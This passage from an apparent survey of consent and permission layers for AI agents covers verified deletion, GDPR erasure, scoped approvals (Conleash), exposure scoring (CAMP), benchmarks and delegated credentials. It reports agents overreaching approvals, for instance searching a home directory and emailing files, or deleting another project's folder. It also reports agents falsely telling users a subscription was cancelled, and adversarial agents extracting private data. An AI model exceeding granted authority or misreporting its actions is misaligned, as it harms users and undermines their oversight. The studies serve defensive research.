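2. leaves a marker showing that the fact has been deleted;
3. has each store remove its entries;
4. searches the stores again to confirm that the entries are gone; and
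5. issues a sealed receipt, which reports complete erasure only if every store passed.

A separate command deletes a user's whole profile. It first writes an entry in an audit log, and if that fails, it deletes nothing. It then works through every table that holds the profile's data, including tables developers added after writing the command, and counts what is left. If the system can't confirm a deletion, it doesn't count it as complete, even if the deletion succeeded.

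In all 200 runs of the deletion test, the three stores erased everything they should have and left another user's data unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the runs repeated one fixed scenario, so they can reveal unstable software but cannot establish a general failure rate. The test also left out the index that the system uses for fast searches by meaning. Erasure does not cover backups or copies on other machines. The receipt covers the facts named in the request, so a summary stored as a separate fact would presumably need its own deletion.

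SuperLocalMemory gives the user evidence about particular live stores. LinEra also covers backups and summaries, but it is a research prototype of about 400 lines of code. Neither can recall a message already sent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a good reason to test deletion features rather than trust descriptions of them. Their earlier work presented a feature meant to make the system forget information from less trusted sources sooner. When they examined their own stores, they found that the software called this feature for every fact, but it had never changed anything. The feature looked for a column in the wrong database table, did not find it, and defaulted to treating every source as fully trusted, without showing an error message.

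### Withdrawal and erasure in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats withdrawal and erasure as separate rights. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, though this does not make earlier use of their data unlawful. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. This requirement would be hard for many assistants to meet, because they store personal details without being asked, and most participants in the FENCE study could not find the memory controls without help.

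Withdrawing consent doesn't always end a company's right to use the data. Kochar and colleagues note that consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. A company that relies on another ground, such as performing a contract, may be able to continue. When an agent handles the data, different copies could be held on different grounds. The assistant's provider might hold Alice's address with her consent, while a shop that delivered a parcel there might need it for its accounts.

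Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, including when they have withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing the data. The company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, among other exceptions. Deleting a conversation may therefore remove it from the screen and from the agent's memory while the company lawfully keeps a copy for longer. The permission layer should at least prevent the agent from using that copy, and the user should be able to see why the company kept it and when it will be deleted.

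*Forgotten @ Scale* (2019), written before agents of this kind existed, describes why large organisations struggled with deletion requests. They had to find the data across many systems, comply with retention rules that override erasure, and preserve evidence and audit logs. The paper proposes a central service that registers each request, starts a deletion in every system, tracks each deletion until it finishes, and reports what was deleted. An agent's memory would be one more system to cover, and a difficult one, because the model may have reworded the data so that a search for the original text finds nothing.

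Under Article 19, a company that erases data must also tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, so that they can erase it too. GAAP's disclosure log would identify those recipients, but not anyone they passed the data on to, which is a bigger problem when the recipient is another agent. Without such a log, the company would have to reconstruct the list of recipients from records of the agent's tool calls, and those records may contain the data it has to erase.

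## Keeping permissions accurate over many turns

A user can withdraw a permission only after noticing that it no longer fits. This is hard to notice during a long task, because each of the agent's steps may comply with a rule the user set. A permission layer usually checks each step against its rules separately, but the user agreed to a whole task, with limits that nobody wrote down.

The agent may apply an early approval to an action the user never had in mind. It may give out details that are harmless individually but together identify someone. Or the user may change their mind while the rules stay the same.

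### An approval reused for a different action

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a product enquiry. The agent asks to search some files for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory, finds sensitive files and emails them out using a tool the user has also approved. Software that records approvals by tool name treats both searches as the same action. MCP provides no way to tie consent to particular values in a call or to revoke it later.

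Their system, Conleash, sits between the agent and its MCP tools. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete or run a program). It then orders these properties from narrow to broad:

one file ⊑ its folder ⊑ the whole computer

internal network ⊑ public internet

{read} ⊑ {read, write}

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A new call *c* falls within an earlier approval *a* only if it is no broader on any of the four properties:

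*c* ⊑ *a* if and only if source(*c*) ⊑ source(*a*), destination(*c*) ⊑ destination(*a*), sensitivity(*c*) ⊑ sensitivity(*a*) and effects(*c*) ⊑ effects(*a*)

Suppose the user has approved reading anything in the sales folder. The agent can then read another price list there without a prompt. Conleash prompts the user if the agent tries to search the home directory, because the source is too broad, or to delete a file in the sales folder, because the effect is too broad. When several earlier rules cover a call, the most specific one applies. If the most specific rules conflict, Conleash prompts the user.

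Conleash's permission prompts let users choose how widely an approval applies, such as to this file, this folder or the folder above it, and each choice becomes a new rule. Users can also write bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and later approvals don't override them. Conleash carries a file's sensitivity label from step to step, so compressing the file doesn't get it past the ban.

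A language model sorts each call into these categories and translates the bans, and a fixed logic program makes the decision. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee therefore covers only the model's description of the call, which may differ from what the call does.

Conleash might have held back the message with Robb's address if Robb had first marked his reply template as sensitive. An approval for ordinary replies would not cover sensitive data, but Conleash counts data as sensitive only if it comes from a place the user has marked or from other sensitive data.

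### How Conleash performed

To test Conleash, Li and colleagues built ConsentBench, a set of 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 real MCP servers, including Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote the sequences, which are 2 to 19 calls long, and the researchers reviewed them. The correct answer for each call is allow, ask or deny.

| What happens in the sequence | One server: sequences | One server: every decision correct | Several servers: sequences | Several servers: every decision correct |
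|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls stay within earlier approvals | 163 | 100.0% | 40 | 85.0% |
| A call exceeds an earlier approval | 559 | 97.0% | 81 | 84.0% |
| A call breaks one of the user's bans | 118 | 86.4% | 23 | 73.9% |
| All sequences | 840 | 96.1% | 144 | 82.6% |

Conleash decided 98.2% of individual calls correctly and caught all 1,440 calls that exceeded an earlier approval. It did less well on bans, some of which its categories can't express. For example, it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it doesn't distinguish a company's own email addresses from other people's. Most of the other errors were unnecessary questions, caused when the model classified similar calls differently.

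The benchmark's correct answers come from simulating the consent process with the same boundaries that Conleash uses. The benchmark therefore shows that Conleash applies its own definition consistently, but not that people would object to the calls it flags.

The same applies to a second test, although its data came from ordinary work. Six developers at two companies supplied 50 sessions with 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which crossed a boundary. Conleash caught 278 of them (95.5%). "Always allow" caught none because it never asks again. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges each call's risk, stopped six. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Auto mode has a different purpose, to stop actions that look dangerous in themselves. It keeps no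 record of what the user approved earlier.

In a study with 16 people, participants chose some form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Each Conleash approval covered only a limited area, and a call outside that area triggered a new prompt, which limits the risk of choosing "always allow" more often. Existing approvals let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash.

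A new prompt protects people only if they read it, and 13 of the participants had said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Li and colleagues mainly report which options people chose and which design they liked, not how much overreach people would let through, which Yan's experiment measured.

### Approvals that run out

Conleash cannot express "allow for today", so a carefully limited approval can still outlast the task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes two extremes that designers often choose between. They either grant access for a whole session, during which nobody reconsiders the permission, or require the user to confirm every action. The paper proposes tying the permission to the state of the task instead, under a fixed ceiling that nothing during the run can raise.

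A permission can also expire once the agent has used it. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent has to pay a caterer whose name appears only in an email. The policy allows one payment, up to a maximum amount, to one of three approved suppliers. The email determines which supplier the agent pays, but the account number comes from the company's records. After the payment, the agent can't reuse the permission for a second invoice.

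*Concordat* (2026) builds the required order of steps into the software. For example, an airline might require an agent to describe a booking change and get a "yes" from the customer before making it. An ordinary agent has the tool for changing bookings from the start, and the developer relies on the model to wait. Concordat withholds the tool until a person has confirmed. On a set of airline tasks that included pressure to skip this step, the ordinary agent broke the rule with two models, while the Concordat agent never did and completed a similar share of tasks.

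### Harmless details that add up

Even if every approval is narrow and current, the agent may disclose too much in total. Suppose a city has one million inhabitants. One in 500 works for a certain employer, one in 70 lives in a certain district, and one in 200 has a certain illness. Each detail fits thousands of people. If the three are independent, the expected number of people who match all of them is

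1,000,000 × 1/500 × 1/70 × 1/200 ≈ 0.14

The employer alone matches 2,000 people, and the employer and district together match about 29. On average, about 0.14 other people would share all three of a user's details, so the user has roughly an 87% chance of being the only match. Real details are often related, which makes them less identifying. If one in ten of the employer's staff lived in that district, about 200 people would match the first two details and one would match all three. A stranger would also need another source that connects the details to a name.

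Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a running score for this kind of exposure. CAMP sits between the user and a remote language model and keeps a list of the types of personal detail the user has mentioned. Each type has a weight *w* for how much it could reveal alone, such as 0.30 for an employer, 0.50 for a location and 0.85 for a medical condition. After each message, CAMP computes

score = Σ *w*(*v*) × (1 + 0.3 × deg(*v*))

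where *v* runs over the types mentioned so far and deg(*v*) is the number of other types that have appeared in the same session. Every new type therefore also raises the contribution of the earlier ones. In Panjwani's example of a banking assistant, a customer gives a name, a city, an employer and an income over several messages.

| Latest detail | Sum of weights | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
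| Name | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| City | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.43 |
| Employer | 1.40 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| Income | 2.00 | 1.9 | 3.80 |

With the threshold at 2.0, CAMP would step in when the customer mentions the employer. It replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones, using the same substitute for the same detail, and sends this version to the model. It then restores the real details in the model's reply before the customer sees it. Some items, such as social security and credit card numbers, never go to the model, whatever the score.

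Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations about health, hiring, finance and everyday matters, each 7 to 10 messages long. CAMP intervened between turns 2 and 5. The comparison system, which processes each message separately, exposed three to six types of detail per conversation, and Panjwani reports that CAMP exposed none.

That zero can only apply to messages CAMP sends after it starts rewriting them. Below the threshold, it forwards messages unchanged, so the model's provider may already have the customer's name and city in its logs. Someone with access to those logs, the kind of attacker CAMP is supposed to guard against, could compare the early messages with the rewritten ones and identify the customer behind the invented person.

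The comparison is also hard to interpret because both systems detect details with Microsoft's Presidio, though CAMP adds some patterns of its own. A filter that masked every name and place Presidio found would have blocked many of these details from the first message onward. Neither system can protect a detail that Presidio misses, such as a workplace the user describes without naming. In the health conversation, the five listed types of detail would give a final score of 8.03, but Panjwani reports 6.82, so the detector may have missed or mislabelled something.

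CAMP's score accounts for the type of information but not how rare the value is, so a city of eight million adds as much as a village of eight hundred, though the village is far more identifying. CAMP also starts again with each session and, unlike GAAP's disclosure log, doesn't keep a separate record for each recipient.

*PlanTwin* (2026) replaces the score with a budget. A remote model plans tasks from an abstract description of the user's data, and the system limits how much it discloses in total about each item. In a run of 58 tasks, the agent used up the budgets in all ten subject areas and PlanTwin excluded eight items entirely, but overall planning quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. A limit on total disclosure can therefore have little effect on planning quality, at least where the planner can work from abstract descriptions. An agent that has to give a restaurant a real phone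 number can't work from abstract descriptions alone.

### Longer conversations with other agents

How quickly disclosures build up depends on the model. *Loose Lips* (2026) simulated conversations between two agents and compared leakage after one round with leakage after six. For the smallest of three models, leakage rose from 15.8% to 49.5% under one set of instructions. For a larger one it stayed at about 24%, and for the third it rose from 5.5% to 7.7%. A model that leaks steadily from the start needs a check on its first message, because a running total of disclosures would catch the leak too late.

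Assistants leak much more private data when the other agent is working against the user. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as assistants that planned travel, bought homes and chose insurance for 12 invented users by talking to an outside agent. The outside agent sought private data in 611 cases and an unauthorised action in 253. Depending on the model, it obtained private data in 37% to 88% of cases and an unauthorised action in 2% to 60%. The more capable models completed the tasks better but leaked more.

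These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. About a third of the private items raised the same difficulty as the restaurant booking, because the task needed them only in a less specific form. For example, an estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants a guest room, but not who visits or how often.

### When the user's wishes change

A user's wishes may also change after they set the rules. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested how well agents follow a user's current wishes while a booking website pursues its own interests. Liu published the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it, replacing all the original results.

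The agent books flights, hotels, doctors, plumbers and other services in 16 areas. It has the user's request, standing rules, dated notes on past preferences and 12 personal details. Under a typical set of rules, it must choose the cheapest option that meets the requirements, stay under a budget, share only what the service needs, and ask before sharing two named details, such as a phone number. Each of 192 situations has an ordinary version and nine variations that each change one thing, such as an outdated note or a new requirement halfway through. This makes 1,920 booking scenarios. Another 288 scenarios involve cancelling a subscription.

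A booking succeeds only if the agent does all of the following:

- places the order the user would have placed, or none if nothing qualifies
- shares no detail the service doesn't need
- asks before sharing a detail the user wants to control
- stays within its spending authority
- reports truthfully what it did

Liu separately counts unnecessary questions, since an agent could succeed every time by asking about everything. The 17 models, all with publicly available weights, succeeded in 2% to 82% of the test bookings. A simple program that follows fixed rules succeeded in all of them and asked no unnecessary questions. The more successful models generally asked fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest ones kept repeating themselves.

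Changes to the user's requirements did not clearly hurt the agents' performance. When an outdated note contradicted a newer one, agents broke the current requirement in 21% of runs, compared with 19% without the old note, a difference that could be chance. When the user added a requirement halfway through, success rose by 10 points. Liu explains that the new requirement made the choice easier by leaving only one suitable option.

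Agents did worse when the user had not made up their mind. When the notes showed that the user was undecided and wanted to be asked, agents asked in only 46% of runs. Agents do not always act on information available to them. Ding and colleagues similarly report that agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even after retrieving it from memory.

In the cancellation tests, agents accepted a special offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 obstructed cancellations, and all 168 cases came from four of the models. When the same request came with one sentence ruling out special offers in advance, no agent accepted an offer or a pause in 1,343 obstructed cancellations. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that failed to cancel, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled, so the user would keep paying with no reason to check.

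### A filter that does not know the user's rules

Liu tried several remedies on two of the models. The most effective was adding a checklist of what counts as success to the agent's instructions. This raised one model's success rate from 40% to 49%, which closed 15% of the gap between that model and the rule-following program.

Another remedy was a firewall that removed advertising labels, countdown banners, reviews and optional form fields before the agent saw them. For the same model, it cut the share of runs with unnecessary disclosures from 8.8% to 0.3%. But the share of runs in which the agent revealed a controlled detail without asking only fell from 27% to 25%, and for the other model it stayed at 25%.

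The firewall could not have done much about these violations. In nearly 98% of them across all the models, the service needed the detail. The agent's mistake was not asking the user first when the user had told it to. A separate component that checks only whether a website is manipulative or a field is necessary would miss this mistake. To catch it, the component also needs the user's own rule.

This is a weakness of that particular filter more than of separation. A permission layer that held the rule "ask before sharing my phone number" could block any form containing the number until the user had answered, without understanding why the user cares. Liu did not test such a layer. The violations occurred in 27% of the first model's runs, so preventing all of them could raise its success rate by at most 27 points, from 40% to 67%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of those runs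 also failed for other reasons, such as booking the wrong hotel, and a permission layer can't correct a poor choice that breaks no rule.

The rule-following program's perfect score also makes fixed rules look better than they are. Liu gave the program a vocabulary that links each phrase a user might use to a property of the options, but a real user who writes "somewhere quiet, you know what I'm like" supplies no such link. The test also left out the strongest commercial models, and the models it included were fairly small or ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

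A layer that starts with the right rules can end up enforcing outdated ones. If the user says halfway through a task, "Don't give anyone my work number any more", and only the task agent receives the message, the layer will keep enforcing the old rule. The layer needs to receive the user's words directly, because if it relied on the task agent's summary, a hijacked agent could invent a rule change.

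### Session policies that can only reduce authority

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a layer that turns each request into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted actions, the data they may touch and any limits. Only an authenticated message from the user can produce a certificate, not text from attachments, websites, tools or the agent's memory.

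The certificate reduces what the agent may do but never adds to it:

*P*session(*u*) ⪯ *P*static(*a*)

*P*static(*a*) is everything the application *a* may ever do, *P*session(*u*) is what the agent may do for the request *u*, and ⪯ means "permits no more than". Suppose a company lets an agent read, export, create and delete records. An employee asks it to show this month's records and summarise anything unusual. The certificate permits only reading and summarising this month's records, so the layer hides the export tool and would refuse a direct call to it. If the employee instead asked the agent to create an entry for 23.50, the layer would reject an entry for 2,350.

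A request such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve" needs two certificates. The first lets the agent find and show the records. The layer issues the second only after the user picks a record and confirms its deletion, and it covers only that record. An early approval therefore can't authorize a later deletion, and old certificates expire as the conversation continues.

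Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. The first is that the layer can never exceed the static permissions, even if the model that reads the request makes a mistake. The second is that the agent stays within the request, which depends on the certificate being accurate. If the model misreads "summarise the records" as permission to export them, the certificate is still narrower than the static policy, but it allows an export the user never asked for.

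In their tests, the layer removed all unsafe access in 176 invented tasks when it was given correct certificates in advance. With language models in the loop, no unsafe action ran to completion in the end-to-end trials, but the layer wrongly accepted between 9% and 27% of unsafe proposals as drafts awaiting review, depending on the set-up. These drafts are a risk because a reviewer may approve one by mistake. Stricter handling removed them but substantially reduced the useful work done.

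A policy that can only narrow is also a problem when the user legitimately expands the task, for example by asking an agent to compare flights and then saying "book the second one." In Zhu and Wang's design, the new message can produce a new certificate, as long as the static permissions include booking. Trident lets a task's permissions grow only within an outer policy, and only after a check and the user's confirmation. Both designs therefore rely on someone having set a sensible outer limit.

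Conleash instead starts with narrow rules and widens them with each approval. It should need fewer prompts over time, but its rules may come to cover more than the user remembers agreeing to. Certificates avoid this build-up by starting again with each request, but the system has to interpret the user correctly every time. The two could be combined, with Conleash's accumulated approvals as the outer limit and a certificate for the current task, though neither group tested this.

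### No test follows the data all the way

All these tests are short or cover one kind of problem. ConsentBench's longest sequence has 19 calls, Liu's agents get at most 14 actions, and each of CAMP's four conversations stays within one session. None shows whether a person's permissions would still match their wishes after several months.

Existing tests also can't be combined into an overall result. Lahjouji and Colaco explain how a system could pass every one of them and still leak data. An agent might read a value from a database, save it in memory and later forward it to another agent. A database test would end before the value reached memory, and a memory test would start without a record of the database's rules. They call for one benchmark that covers all of an agent's data sources under a single policy. There is also no method yet for combining the separate guarantees of a database,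 a memory store and a messaging channel into one guarantee for the whole task.

Safeguards that score well on separate tests may still fail on the same cases, and only testing them together can show whether they do. If two checks each miss 5% of leaks, using both could miss anywhere from none to 5%, depending on how many leaks get past both.

Ding and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they examined for agents with lasting memory combined real actions, a privacy or consent limit, and recovery after a bad memory. They propose a test protocol that adds restarts, contradictory updates, deletion requests and withdrawn permissions to realistic tasks. In such a test, an agent might save a home address from an email and need it for a delivery three weeks later, after the user has withdrawn permission to share it. The evaluator would then check the agent's messages, tool calls, memory and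 logs for the address.

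## Passing permissions on to other agents and companies

A permission layer can check every message that leaves the user's agent, but it can't control what the recipient does next. If the recipient is another agent, it may pass the data on. The user's limits then hold only if someone sends them with the data and each later recipient follows them.

### A trip booking, hop by hop

Kochar and colleagues trace a booking through several companies. A user asks their agent to book a trip. The agent reads the user's calendar through an MCP server and passes the booking to a software travel agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A2A is a standard that lets agents from different makers exchange messages and delegate tasks. The travel agent then contacts a booking system through MCP and a hotel's agent through A2A. The travel agent, the booking system and the hotel's agent all end up with the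 traveller's name and dates.

The permissions in this table are ones a careful traveller might want to attach:

| Hop | Data that moves | Permission that should go with it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar to user's agent | Free dates | Read these dates, for this trip only | The user's permission layer |
| User's agent to travel agent | Name, dates | Book one trip, share only what the booking needs, keep nothing afterwards | The user's permission layer before sending, then the travel company |
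| Travel agent to booking system | Name, dates | Make this booking, no marketing | The travel company before sending, then the booking system's operator |
| Travel agent to hotel agent | Name, dates | Reserve one room, no further sharing | The travel company before sending, then the hotel |

A web browser sends every request itself, so it can attach the user's preference to each one. Here the user's agent sends only the first message, which goes to the travel agent, and the user may never learn that the hotel's agent exists.

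Neither protocol carries the limits in the third column. MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may access a user's account. If the user agrees, the app receives an access token, which it presents with each request. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an MCP token covers one application, one user's consent and a set of permissions on a single server. The booking system can therefore confirm that the travel agent's token is valid, but the token doesn't record the delegations that led to the call, as *AIP* (2026) points out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that A2A has the same gap.

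Instructions also lose detail as they pass between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which the first agent summarises the user's task, a second agent gets only part of the summary, and a tool call goes out with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool accepts the call as genuine, although nobody can connect it to what the user agreed to.

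These problems are smaller inside one organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, describes existing methods as adequate when a company's agent uses that company's own tools, because one login system and one set of administrators cover everything. Booking a trip involves several companies with separate login systems and administrators.

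### Five kinds of preference

Kochar and colleagues drew up a list of what users should be able to decide, based on privacy laws, studies of opt-outs and an audit of 30 AI products. Data minimisation is the default, and anything beyond it needs the user's explicit agreement. The list has five categories:

- **Presence:** whether a company may add an agent to the user's software, and whether the agent may run in the background. A user can want an agent to be available without wanting it to be active.
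- **Collection:** what the agent may gather. This includes data people produce without noticing, such as text they delete before sending a message, and the agent's record of its own actions.
- **Later use:** whether anyone may use the data for advertising, inferences about the user, analytics or model training, pass it further along the chain, or let employees read it.
- **Persistence:** whether the agent may stay after finishing the task. A user who lets it stay can still forbid it to start anything new, or to spread to other apps and devices.
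- **Autonomy:** which decisions the agent may make alone. Users can sort actions by how sensitive, serious or reversible they are. If the user is unavailable, the agent must hold the question for them or decline to act.

Most of the limits in the trip table concern how data is used later. Persistence and autonomy also matter, for example if a booking platform starts tracking fares or signs the traveller up for a newsletter without asking. The agent is not allowed to express preferences on the user's behalf, which seems to exclude assistants that predict people's choices and act on them. The list covers only future handling of data, so it offers no way to delete data a company already has.

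### Attaching the preference to each message

MCP and A2A have no field for privacy preferences, but both have a "meta" field for extra information. Kochar and colleagues used this field to attach a privacy preference to each message in eight prototypes, and compared the results with and without the preference.

In the travel-planning prototype, a user asks for help with a five-day trip to Japan. The user's agent sends the request to a search agent over A2A, the search agent calls a web search tool over MCP, and a third agent turns the results into an itinerary. By default, the system saves the trip to the user's profile and logs the interaction. With a privacy preference set, the MCP server blocks both and also stops the system from reading the user's past interactions. Nothing about the trip remains after the conversation, and the user gets the same itinerary. This is encouraging, but the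 researchers wrote the server that enforces the preference, and one itinerary is little evidence of how often a user's history would have improved the answer.

The productivity prototype deals with tools added after a user signs up. For example, a user agrees to let an assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour in the background. Without a check, the assistant can use both immediately, even though the original agreement didn't cover them. The prototype checks every tool call against a dated version of the tool categories the user accepted, and keeps tools in new categories off until the user approves them.

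A check by category would miss a tool that starts doing something new. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. The paper proposes that each tool come with a description of the data it can send, the recipients and the changes it can make. The permission layer would compare that description with the user's policy. Someone would have to keep the descriptions accurate, as with GAAP's annotations.

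In the product-research prototype, an agent looks up the iPhone 17 on the sites of eight technology publishers. All its calls pass through software run by the language model's provider. By default, the publishers and the provider log every call. If the user opts out, the publishers that honour the preference stop logging, but the provider's log barely changes. It still lists which publishers the agent contacted, in what order and with which questions. Recording the opt-out in that log would add another piece of tracked data.

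The provider's log is the most revealing of the nine because each publisher sees only its own part of the search. A preference that reaches only the final recipients therefore misses the company with the fullest record. Routers, which forward requests to whichever model is cheapest or available, add another such company. Kochar and colleagues cite tests of 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine of the routers injected malicious code, and 17 accessed the testers' cloud credentials. Kochar and colleagues recommend avoiding any route on which an intermediary's stated practices conflict with the user's preferences, even if this limits the choice of services.

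All three prototypes attach the preference successfully, but they differ in who runs the software that has to act on it. Kochar and colleagues similarly point out that a user can inspect their own computer to confirm that an agent kept nothing, but has to trust a cloud company's word.

### Lessons from web privacy signals

Web developers have tried to automate privacy choices before. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a web standard in 2002, let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read and act on. Nobody enforced it, and few sites adopted it. With Do Not Track, the browser instead sent each site the user's request not to be tracked. It depended on companies regulating themselves, and Kochar and colleagues say it failed for the same reason.

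Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically very similar to Do Not Track. The browser adds a line to each request that means "do not sell or share my data". The main difference is legal. According to W3C, the web standards organisation, at least the states of California and Colorado treat the signal as a legally binding opt-out. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions. From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to offer the setting. Kochar and colleagues report that compliance is improving steadily but slowly.

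GPC has legal force, but PPC Land's *Explaining GPC* describes how the signal stops at the publisher's site, which must translate it into the advertising industry's own format before passing it on. A site can also publish a file announcing that it supports GPC, but this means only that the site knows about the signal, not that it complies. Agents add more handoffs, and a company can drop the preference at any of them. The law also covers less than the five categories do. GPC gives people in some states a binding way to refuse the sale of their data, but they have no equivalent signal to forbid an agent to run in the background.

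Some newer protocols include a way to communicate consent. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles purchases made through agents, has fields for whether a buyer accepts analytics, marketing or the sale of their data. UCP's *Buyer Consent* (2026) states that the protocol "communicates consent, it does not enforce it". A UCP extension records who set each value, which would help if a buyer later disputes a choice their agent made.

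Other proposals try to get the recipient's agreement first. The MyTerms standard lets a person offer a website a machine-readable contract before dealing with it, and ProjectVRM's *Toward Harmonizing MyTerms (IEEE 7012) with GPC and GPP* (2026) compares the standard with GPC. *Anumati* (2026) would let an MCP server publish a usage policy and require agents to accept it before using its tools. An accepted contract gives a user or a company better evidence in a dispute than an ignored signal, but it can't physically stop the other side from copying the data.

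### Authority that narrows at each hop

Credentials can do something a signal cannot, because a service refuses any action the credential does not cover. The usual rule for delegation, which *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states formally, is that an agent can pass on only authority it already has. If *A* is the set of actions an agent may take, then in the trip example

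*A*(hotel agent) ⊆ *A*(travel agent) ⊆ *A*(user's agent)

The user's agent might have authority to spend $900 on flights and a hotel. It could pass that authority to the travel agent for two fixed dates, and the travel agent could let the hotel's agent charge up to $300 for one room. The hotel's agent could not buy a flight, however it interpreted its instructions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit *K* on further delegation. If the travel agent has *K* = 1, it can delegate to the hotel's agent, which then gets *K* = 0 and can't delegate to anyone else.

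A company can narrow credentials in two main ways. With OAuth Token Exchange, an agent asks a central server for a more limited token for its helper. Central control makes it simpler to withdraw permissions but adds a delay each time they are passed on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also points out that recording who acts for whom is not enough, because OAuth can list everyone in the chain without reducing what any of them may do. The second way is to use credentials such as Macaroons, which *CAPMAS* (2026) adopts. Any holder can add restrictions to a Macaroon without contacting the issuer, which is faster, but the issuer may not know who holds the restricted copies when it needs to cancel them. *AGENTCAP* (2026) addresses this by checking, each time an agent uses a token, that every link in the chain narrowed the permissions and that none has been revoked.

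Narrowing each agent's authority does not limit the agents' combined authority. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and passes that permission to two helpers. Each helper stays within its limit by buying one item, but the user ends up with two. To prevent this, a shared record has to reserve the single purchase for one helper before either can buy.

Restrictions can also be lost when a system turns a user's permission into a credential. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob. Even a perfectly narrowed credential limits only what the hotel's agent can do with other services, so the agent can still keep the traveller's name in its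 own records.

### Cutting off access by number of actions

South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". Many credentials expire after a set time, which works better for people than for fast software. If an agent takes *v* actions per unit of time and its credential has *T* units left when the user withdraws permission, it can take up to *v* × *T* unauthorised actions. South suggests limiting the number of actions instead. An agent whose credential covers *n* actions must request a new one after using them, and the issuer can refuse, so the agent can take at most *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works.

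In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated four methods. In one scenario, a single agent took 100 actions per time step. In another, ten slower agents worked in a three-level delegation chain.

| How agents lose access | Unauthorised actions, one fast agent | Unauthorised actions, ten slower agents |
|---|---|---|
| Credential expires after a set time | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Agent checks its permission periodically | 2,400 | 35.3 |
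| Issuer notifies agents immediately | 500 | 14.9 |
| Credential expires after a set number of actions | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent's results match the formulas exactly because the simulation follows them, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real networks. A limit on actions did not help with the slower agents, and immediate notification worked best. The time limit had an advantage in this comparison, however, because those credentials had only 20 time steps left when the issuer withdrew them.

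A personal assistant that acts once a minute would take about one unauthorised action under a one-minute limit, but up to 50 under a limit of 50 actions. A credential that expires at whichever limit comes first would limit both time and the number of actions. Smaller action limits require more frequent renewal, after 10% of actions with a limit of 10 compared with 2% with a limit of 50. The limit applies to each credential separately, so three agents with 50 actions each could take 150 between them.

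Some actions continue without the original credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists tokens created from it, queued jobs, and operations that a service has accepted and will finish without checking again. If the traveller cancels after the hotel's system has stopped responding, the cancellation prevents another attempt, but the hotel may already have taken the booking. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the room as possibly booked until the hotel confirms either way.

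### The address the first restaurant already has

A limit of 50 actions may not protect private data, because a single action can disclose it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) describes an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to make a reservation. The attempt fails and the agent moves on to another restaurant, which the user might have preferred anyway, but the first restaurant still has the address.

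The user can now withdraw every permission the agent holds without affecting that copy. As Parakhin puts it, revoking a credential "does not revoke *knowledge*". European law may require the restaurant to delete the address on request, but someone has to know that the restaurant received it. For websites, *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) concludes that when a user withdraws consent, organisations need to tell the companies they shared data with, but it found that data protection authorities had set no specific requirements for doing so.

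Preventing the disclosure is more promising. The agent could ask both restaurants whether they have a table, and send the address only to the one that accepts, if that restaurant needs it at all. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that an agent should compare plans before it asks for permission. A permission layer that checks only one plan can confirm that each disclosure is necessary for that plan, but miss another plan that needs fewer disclosures.

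### Other people's data

Suppose the traveller is going with a friend, and the agent sends the airline the friend's name and passport number. The preference attached to the message is the traveller's. The friend may object to marketing or to storage by the travel company, but has no setting to change.

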